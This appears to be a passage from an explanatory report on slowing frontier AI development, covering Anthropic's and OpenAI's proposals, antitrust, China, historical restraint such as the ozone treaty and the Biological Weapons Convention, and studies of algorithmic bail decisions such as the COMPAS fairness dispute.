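The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop the next one. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait adds a fixed time to each generation of models, so it slows development most when generations are short. If each model took a year to develop and work on the next could not begin without it, a 90-day wait would reduce the pace by a fifth. If AI cut development time to 30 days, the same wait would reduce the pace by three-quarters. In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers could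 keep working with older models.

Anthropic also announced delays, mainly to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The table compares these delays with OpenAI's September pause.

| Company | What it delayed | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Security tests of its own systems |
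| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller research projects |
| Anthropic | General release of some newer models | Until it is better at detecting misuse | Sales of models already on the market |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to make later models more capable | 14 days after training | Work on safety and security |

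Amodei said no security incident had prompted the pretraining delay, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. UA.News reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and was moving more than 100 others. It was also training sensitive models on isolated computers to make it harder to steal their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

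Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay is small compared with the recent speed-up, which METR put at 1.9 times. At that rate, even if Anthropic had made no progress for six weeks, it would have advanced about 1.7 times as fast over a year as it did before.

Google did not slow down in the same period. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic also kept selling models, and released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month it had planned to start the postponed training run.

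OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's, even if the AI is perfectly obedient. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. Before crossing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor what its models are doing.

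They want to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published on 22 November. The figures are averages of the logarithm of perplexity, so lower figures mean better predictions. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%.

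| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Models that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

These figures show why a limit based on perplexity would be hard to set, because small improvements in prediction have come with very large changes in what models can do. Pachocki admits that companies use different data, and that letting a model reason before it answers makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI also measured perplexity on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check its figures.

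The two companies' proposals suit different games. Altman and Brockman say they make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. This is the trust problem of the stag hunt, and shared measurements could help solve it. Amodei does not expect every company to comply voluntarily, so he wants a law, which is the right remedy for a prisoner's dilemma. A law would still work in a stag hunt, though it would impose some unnecessary burdens, whereas OpenAI's standards would fail in a prisoner's dilemma as soon as one company decided to ignore them. Publishing capability figures could make the race more dangerous, as it does in the Armstrong model, unless somebody also checks the companies' precautions.

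### Self-interest and regulatory capture

Critics suspect that the companies are asking for rules that would benefit them, a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, who argues that frontier labs with large legal teams would write rules that shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei talks at length about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who could switch it off.

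Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Amodei's essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic began trading on the stock market, and that no outsider had seen the original November date. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day. Index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay. As early as June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's call to slow down was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

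Anthropic's delay is probably real. The company had already disclosed in its October prospectus that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month, and it listed safety measures among the risks to its revenue. As Tech Trenches acknowledges, a false statement in the prospectus would expose Anthropic to lawsuits. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay at least a month before the essay that drew public praise for the decision.

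Some of Amodei's proposals are also the opposite of what an incumbent trying to capture its regulator would normally want. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new law. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. An agency that can halt a training run could favour a well-connected company, and people in the AI industry have already spent heavily on the midterms. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and by allowing quick appeals to a court, though appeals would also slow the agency down.

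### Antitrust law and enforcement

A company may slow down on its own, but American antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree to do together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay products could look like a cartel. Safety is a weak defence because, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that they had banned competitive bidding to protect the public from dangerous buildings. The Court held that an industry cannot justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that only Congress can make that exception.

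This is a reason for the government to be involved, and Amodei recognised in September that some kinds of coordination would need its support. Companies can lawfully ask Congress for a rule that binds all of them, and they generally have more freedom to agree on how to measure a risk than on how much to produce. OpenAI's idea of a common way to measure risk is therefore legally safer than its idea of a common limit. The Defense Production Act already lets the government protect some voluntary agreements made for national defence from antitrust suits, and officials used it for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

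Enforcement is a problem for both companies' proposals. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI has not explained where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Zvi doubts that Amodei's principles would force companies to change much, because a company could technically comply with a risk-reporting rule while hiding what matters. He also reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

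The evaluators have still been useful. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV. A law could specify what evaluators may see and publish, which would help in cases like METR's study of Anthropic, where the company redacted much of the evidence. At present, a company that breaks a promise mainly risks embarrassment, which may hurt it less than falling two months behind a competitor.

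### China

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. Much of the benefit of following comes from distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Chinese companies can also copy methods that others have shown to work, and buy training material more cheaply once it is no longer new.

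The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, calculates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. From the limited evidence in known cases of distillation, it estimates that distillation closes half of that lead. Epoch AI compared released models and found a gap of about seven months, which is consistent with this calculation. ChinaTalk thinks the true gap is about two months longer, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

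If these figures are right, an American slowdown would also slow China. When American companies finish their models on time but release them six months late, Chinese developers have to wait six months longer to copy them, so the American lead may hardly change. Limits on computing power or AI-assisted research would shrink the lead more, but ChinaTalk doubts that they would eliminate it.

This conclusion depends on China's continued reliance on American models. Anthropic says new defences have cut the data distillers can collect by 90% to 99%. If those defences last, Chinese developers will fall further behind, but they will also have less to lose when American companies slow down. But the defences may not last, because resellers offer access to Claude in China through a grey market, and users can still see a coding agent's actions even when the company hides the agent's reasoning.

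The length of a slowdown matters more than any of these details. A six-week halt in American progress would cut a seven-month lead by only about a fifth, even if Chinese developers kept their present pace. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for could eliminate the lead. Chinese developers would probably slow down as they caught up and had less to copy, but nobody has tested by how much.

A brief American pause therefore does not need China's agreement, but a long one probably needs either an agreement or tighter controls on the chips China can buy. According to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, Amodei supports three bills on chip exports, and in late November Congress was considering adding them to a defence bill. The American and Chinese governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents but have not agreed on any limit to development.

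## The ozone treaty and other technologies that were restrained

The strongest counterexample to the pessimists' argument is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone, a gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to cut production of these profitable chemicals before scientists had proved how much damage the chemicals were doing. Every country eventually joined. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

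### From a theory to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic and did not burn, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that their stability was also what made them dangerous. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

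1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom to start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Many Americans stopped buying spray cans before anyone had measured any loss of ozone from CFCs, and the manufacturer SC Johnson dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. CFCs were easy to replace in sprays because pumps and other gases worked nearly as well. But their use in cooling and foam kept growing, while new calculations predicted smaller ozone losses and politicians lost interest. The Slovenian article *Okoljski uspeh* quotes Molina's later remark that many of those years were frustrating.

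In March 1985 about 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third in about a decade. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to freeze CFC consumption and then halve it by 1998.

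Scientists were still arguing about the cause of the hole, and some blamed unusual winds. Research aircraft flying through it that month found that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations, was highest, but those results came out after the signing. The governments therefore acted on a forecast, which the pessimists say governments rarely do. The recent alarm over the hole helped, although historians disagree about how much the hole influenced negotiators, who formally left it out of their calculations.

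The 1987 cuts would not have been enough to save the ozone layer, but members tightened them repeatedly.

| Year | What members agreed |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Halve CFC consumption by 1998 |
| 1990 | End it by 2000, and pay poorer countries to switch |
| 1992 | End it by 1996 in rich countries, and limit HCFCs, an early replacement |
| 2007 | Phase out HCFCs sooner |
| 2016 | Cut HFCs, a later replacement, by 80% or more over three decades |

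Developing countries had until 2010 to stop using CFCs. The 2016 Kigali Amendment corrects a side effect of the treaty, the use of HFCs in place of CFCs. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's briefing note *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) records that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

The ozone layer heals slowly because CFCs last for decades. In its last full scientific assessment, from 2022, the UN expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* by WMO, the UN's weather agency. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Leaks of CFCs and similar chemicals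 could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to research covered in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The leaks come from factories that use these chemicals as raw materials, which the treaty still allows.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year can mislead in either direction. The 2025 hole was among the five smallest since 1992, and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that scientists attributed its size to unusually strong polar winds, and that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

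### Why countries joined and complied

The treaty made staying out expensive. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop selling them CFCs and buying their refrigerators. A country that hoped to profit by making CFCs while others held back would have lost most of its customers. The treaty also took effect only once 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, which gave each country the reassurance players need in a stag hunt, that it would not have to act alone.

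Poorer countries had done little of the damage and wanted cheap refrigerators. China and India refused to join until rich countries created a fund in 1990 to cover the extra cost of switching. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund now has less new money. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million carried over from earlier budgets. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives $965 million for the previous three years, and cites a campaign group's estimate that developing countries would need at least $1.23 billion.

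Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years on the state of the atmosphere and on which substitutes are ready. Members can then speed up existing cuts by a two-thirds vote, which binds all members without new ratification. Only adding new chemicals requires a formal amendment. This process handles the pacing problem better than the EU's approach to AI, where postponing a few deadlines took a new law.

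DuPont, the largest CFC producer, fought regulation for years and stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980. It knew of chemicals that would work, but they cost more, and nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal. In 1986 it began to support international limits. By then it expected American rules anyway, and a treaty would bind its European competitors too. As late as 4 March 1988, its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a NASA-led panel found that ozone was thinning well beyond the Antarctic, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Both science and self-interest mattered, and regulation gave DuPont a financial reason to act on the science by creating a market for the substitutes.

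The United States, the largest producer, also stood to gain from acting even if no other country did, so it wasn't in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the law professor Cass Sunstein compared official American estimates of the protocol's costs and benefits. It would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer. If the country had acted alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. These figures are very rough because they count lives saved as far ahead as 2165, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 60 for the cost of acting alone to exceed the benefits.

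Compliance has been imperfect. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Other scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Emissions of HFC-23, an industrial by-product, are now also higher than countries' reports imply, but in November the treaty's members agreed only to encourage countries to share data voluntarily. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

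### Gene splicing and human cloning

Scientists can sometimes restrain their own work much faster than a treaty can. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses, some of which might cause cancer. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the danger. For riskier experiments, these included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants, and it relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

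The pause worked because it was short and researchers could expect to resume. Few laboratories had the technique, most depended on public money, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. The organisers also left biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that experts can pause over a safety problem they know how to study, but weak evidence that a pause would work for a profitable technology whose makers disagree over what would make it safe.

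Limits on human reproductive cloning have lasted longer. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within a year the Council of Europe had opened for signature a binding ban on cloning human beings, and dozens of countries have since passed their own bans. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the United States still has no federal law specifically banning the practice. Nobody has shown that a cloned child has been born.

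It is hard to know how much credit the bans deserve. Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, so trying the method on people would have been cruel as well as illegal, and infertile couples had other treatments. Embryo editing, a related technology, was a better test of the taboo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, and a Chinese court later jailed him for three years. He was punished for breaking the norm, but it had not stopped him, which matters if one violation could cause a catastrophe.

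### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official sponsors, but it secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. In the early 1990s Matthew Meselson and colleagues interviewed families and found that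 most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site. By then a senior Biopreparat scientist had defected to Britain, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

The Biological Weapons Convention was only a partial failure. The United States had given up its own germ weapons in 1969 and kept to that decision, and most countries have never tried to build any. Even inspections might not have caught the Soviet programme, because vaccine plants and weapons plants use much of the same equipment. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system on similar grounds, adding that inspectors could expose companies' secrets. AI companies now also cite the need to protect secrets when they limit what their evaluators can see.

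### What a list of successes leaves out

AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace works, has collected cases like these. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The list excludes technologies that nobody resisted, so it can show that restraint is possible but not how often it happens. The group has studied only three cases in detail. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs, human genetic engineering and biological weapons as plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

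AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines three cases in detail: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and medical trials that infect volunteers on purpose. It finds that social norms can hold back technologies worth billions or even trillions of dollars, especially when regulators enforce those norms. The group's main doubt is whether anyone was really tempted to pursue these technologies. Infecting volunteers might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by a month or more and saved many lives, but it is unclear that Pfizer would have earned much from the extra month.

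Some of this restraint was probably a mistake. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight raised the cost of building American nuclear plants tenfold, and that forgoing nuclear power has sometimes led to thousands of deaths a year. Regulators get blamed when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, so they lean towards refusal. These cases are evidence that institutions can stop a valuable technology, but not that they choose the right ones to stop.

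Failures are a fairer test of whether institutions can restrain a technology. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, but the last country to sell it for cars did not stop until 2021. Climate change is an even closer comparison, because many of the governments that signed the Montreal Protocol agreed on the Kyoto Protocol ten years later. The same institutions did much better at Montreal, where restraint was cheap. By Sunstein's figures, Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought Americans $12 billion in benefits, and the United States never ratified it.

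### How frontier AI compares

Five conditions recur in discussions of why restraint succeeds. The ratings below are judgements, and a few hand-picked cases cannot establish which conditions are necessary.

| Condition | CFCs | Gene splicing, 1974 | Human cloning | Soviet germ weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Available substitutes | Yes, once companies invested | Partly | Yes | Partly |
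| Visible harm | Yes, from 1985 | No | Yes, in animals | No |
| Verifiable conduct | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Modest cost of restraint | Yes | Yes, for a short pause | Yes | Soviet leaders thought not |

Having few producers did not help in the Soviet case, and biologists paused their work even though no harm was visible. The two conditions that best match the outcomes are a modest cost of restraint and some way of checking behaviour.

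Frontier AI has few producers, which makes it easier to restrain, and its supply chain is narrower still. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Governments could use this supply chain as the ozone treaty used trade, by limiting chip sales to countries that admit inspectors, and could offer poorer members cheap access to AI in return. The ozone treaty's trade rules worked because the main producers were all members, so an AI version would need both the United States and China.

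Substitutes are harder to find for frontier AI models. A new refrigerant could cool food without destroying ozone, but the general ability that makes a frontier model dangerous is also what customers pay for. The nearest substitute for next year's model is this year's model with better safeguards, which may be enough for a short delay like Anthropic's.

The attack on Hugging Face made one kind of harm visible in 2026, but it did little damage, and much of what the public knows comes from the companies or from evaluators they gave access to. Anyone with the right instruments can sample the air for CFCs without asking the manufacturer, but no such test exists for a training run. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas nobody can build a nuclear plant discreetly. Inspectors could count chips and check records of their use,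 but only if governments let them in.

The biggest difference between CFCs and frontier AI is how much restraint costs the companies that sell them. CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except frontier AI. Armed forces also want the technology, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows how far a government may go to keep a weapon it has promised to give up. A pause of a few weeks has proved affordable, but the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would cost far more.

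AI is also harder to restrain because it can be copied. A company has to make more CFCs in a factory, but a thief can copy a finished model's weights in hours, and nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. AI Impacts adds that most past dangers grew with the amount of a technology in use (two nuclear plants produce about twice the waste of one), whereas a single AI system might threaten everyone. The ozone layer could survive some cheating and a 13-year wait between the first warning and the treaty. Controls on chips might hold back dangerous AI for a while, but they would work less well as algorithms become more efficient.

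## Bail decisions by judges and by algorithms

Bail decisions are the most thoroughly studied test of the claim that AI can correct human bias and noise. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may go home until trial, and on what conditions. The judge often has only a few minutes to guess whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges make millions of these decisions a year and courts record what happens next, so researchers can compare judges and algorithms on the same cases.

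### Simple rules against expert judgement

Such comparisons are much older than modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well experts and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of the studies.

Grove and Meehl later defined the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the information informally, sometimes with colleagues. In mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the same information into a forecast. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined the evidence on human health and behaviour. Mechanical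 methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most of the others, the two methods did about equally well. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the expert was more accurate in no more than 5% of the studies.

People tend to be good at collecting information and worse at combining it. A formula weighs each fact the same way every time, so it removes noise even when its weights are crude. But it can't account for anything its designer left out. In Meehl's example, an equation predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but an observer who knows he has just broken his leg should obviously overrule it. Experts who overrule formulas often think they have found a similar exception, but the studies suggest that they are usually wrong.

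### The New York study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases instead of following a formula somebody wrote, to extend this comparison to bail. They used records of more than 750,000 New York City defendants from 2008 to 2013. The program saw each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not their race. It predicted whether the defendant would fail to appear in court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law, so the study's main figures for "crime" mostly refer to missed court dates.

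Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear. This suggests that judges missed some obvious risks, but it doesn't show that the program would have done better overall, because there is no record of what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges may have jailed some defendants for reasons missing from the file, such as threatening behaviour in the courtroom. Jailed defendants could then be riskier than released defendants with identical records, and a program that released them would do worse than predicted.

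The researchers partly solved this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, to whom the court assigns cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of them miss court, while a strict judge with a similar caseload releases 80 and 15 miss court. The program can pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants to jail. If 7 of those 10 were among the people who missed court, 11 no-shows remain among the other 80. The program has then matched the strict judge's release rate with four fewer no-shows, and nobody had to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. In the real data, Kleinberg and colleagues found that the program could match the strictest judges' results with roughly half as many extra detentions.

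This method can only test a program that jails more people than the most lenient judges do. To estimate the effect of replacing all the judges, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar files. On that assumption, the program could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. These are the study's best-known figures, and they depend on a stronger assumption than the comparison between lenient and strict judges.

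Judges may also have aims that the program did not account for. A judge who cares most about violence might reasonably release a harmless defendant who is likely to miss court. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this. They found that every category of crime fell in their simulation, including violent crime, and that the program could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

They also trained a program to predict judges' decisions rather than defendants' behavior. Releasing people according to its predictions gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. The program had only learned the judges' habits, so its advantage probably came from applying them consistently. This suggests that part of what the larger program corrected was noise in the judges' decisions.

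Later research has supported the finding that some judges predict badly, but is more cautious about how many. Ashesh Rambachan, an economist, estimated in 2024 that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic prediction mistakes, according to Courthouse News. His figure is a minimum because his method counts only errors that a judge's preferences could not explain. He found that using an algorithm where judges make such mistakes, a narrower reform than replacing every judge, would improve on current practice. In a related report, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) stress that the task is very hard even for experienced judges.

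All these estimates describe what would have happened if an algorithm had made the decisions. New York has since changed its tools, and Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), two members of the 2018 team, acknowledge support from the non-profit Criminal Justice Agency for building an algorithm for the city. In 2020 the state ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, so the program's old cases no longer resemble those judges see now.

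### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the tool's scores for more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrest records. According to the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), COMPAS had about the same error rate for Black and white defendants, but among people who were not arrested again, it rated Black defendants high-risk disproportionately often. ProPublica's figures were about 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

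Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a score meant the same thing for everyone, because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both sides had their facts broadly right, but they used different definitions of fairness, and a tool usually cannot satisfy both.

Suppose Group A and Group B each have 100 people, and 50 people in Group A and 20 in Group B will reoffend. Tool X catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in Group A, 30 correctly and 20 wrongly, and 20 people in Group B, 12 correctly and 8 wrongly. This means it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in Group A who would not reoffend (40%), compared with 8 of the 80 in Group B (10%).

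Tool Y catches the same number of reoffenders but has equal rates of false alarm.

| | Reoffenders flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right | Non-reoffenders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool X, Group A | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60% | 40% |
| Tool X, Group B | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 60% | 10% |
| Tool Y, Group A | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 75% | 20% |
| Tool Y, Group B | 12 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 43% | 20% |

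A flag from Tool Y is weaker evidence of risk for someone in Group B, where most flags are wrong, so a judge who treats all flags alike will be too hard on that group. Tool X does not have this problem, but it is four times as likely to flag a harmless person in Group A as one in Group B.

Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general rule in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of flags that are right, and c the share of reoffenders whom the tool catches. Then the share of non-reoffenders flagged is

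p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c.

For Group A under Tool X this is 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 40%, and for Group B it is 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 10%. If v and c are the same in both groups, only a difference in p can make the results differ, and it always does unless every flag is right or the tool catches nobody. Better engineering can reduce the conflict by bringing v closer to 100%, but cannot remove it while predictions are imperfect.

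Accuracy cannot settle which kind of fairness to choose. Tool X classifies 72% of the 200 people correctly and Tool Y 73%, which is too small a difference to decide between them. The choice depends on who should bear the mistakes. A legislature might most want to avoid jailing harmless people from one group more often than those from another, or it might most want a warning to indicate the same risk in both groups. The formula applies to human judges too, but the conflict is easier to see with an algorithm because anyone with the data can count its errors.

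The value of p is also disputable. Researchers usually measure new arrests as a proxy for new crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, that group's rate of reoffending will look too high. A score based on those arrests can then lead courts to detain people because of how the police treated their group in the past. Proxies caused a similar problem in Dutch welfare-fraud algorithms.

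COMPAS also has accuracy problems. *Psychological AI* reports that it uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, yet predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed this in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), and found that a formula using only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well. The formula's performance fits Meehl's findings, but the online workers' success seems to contradict them. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues offered an explanation in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right. When Lin and colleagues withheld this feedback, people did worse than the algorithms. Judges seldom get such prompt feedback, and they get none on the defendants they jail.

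### Courts that adopted risk scores

By the late 2010s many American courts were using risk scores, mostly to advise judges. Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, complained that there was virtually no evidence about how this affected crime, jailing or racial disparities. Most research had estimated what would happen if judges followed the scores.

Stevenson studied what happened in Kentucky after a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score. The Intercept (2020) reports her finding that the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, and by more among those rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared as judges returned to their earlier habits. The number of people who left jail rose much less than the change in bail terms suggested, and missed court dates and new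 crimes both increased somewhat. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities after accounting for differences between regions.

Supporters of algorithms can blame the judges for ignoring good advice, but the judges may have retreated because the extra releases led to some extra misconduct. Simulations like the New York one overstate what a score will achieve if judges are free to ignore it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found the same difficulty in Virginia, where judges received risk scores when sentencing. The scores changed who went to prison, but neither imprisonment nor reoffending fell overall. Judges were often lenient with young offenders, whom the tool rated as high-risk because young people reoffend more. Many people would think it reasonable to blame young offenders less, but a prediction of reoffending doesn't take blame into account.

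The most widely discussed free tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed with funding from the philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports that more than 40 jurisdictions have adopted it. One of them, Mecklenburg County in North Carolina, released more defendants after its reforms without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. The county also changed other bail policies, so these results don't show how much the PSA's scores contributed.

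### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a fairer test. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a random half of eligible bail hearings included the PSA's results, which the prosecution and defence also saw, while nobody at the other hearings had them. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, followed the defendants for two years.

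The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and criminal history. It scores the risks of missing court and committing a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a high risk of violence. A local formula turns these results into a recommendation. The presiding official, called a commissioner in Dane County, then chooses between release on a signature, which costs the defendant nothing, and cash bail, which the defendant must pay to leave jail.

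The scores changed decisions modestly. The table shows what commissioners did with defendants who scored 5 for new crime.

| | Signature only | Cash bail up to $500 | Higher cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner saw the scores | 45% | 30% | 25% |
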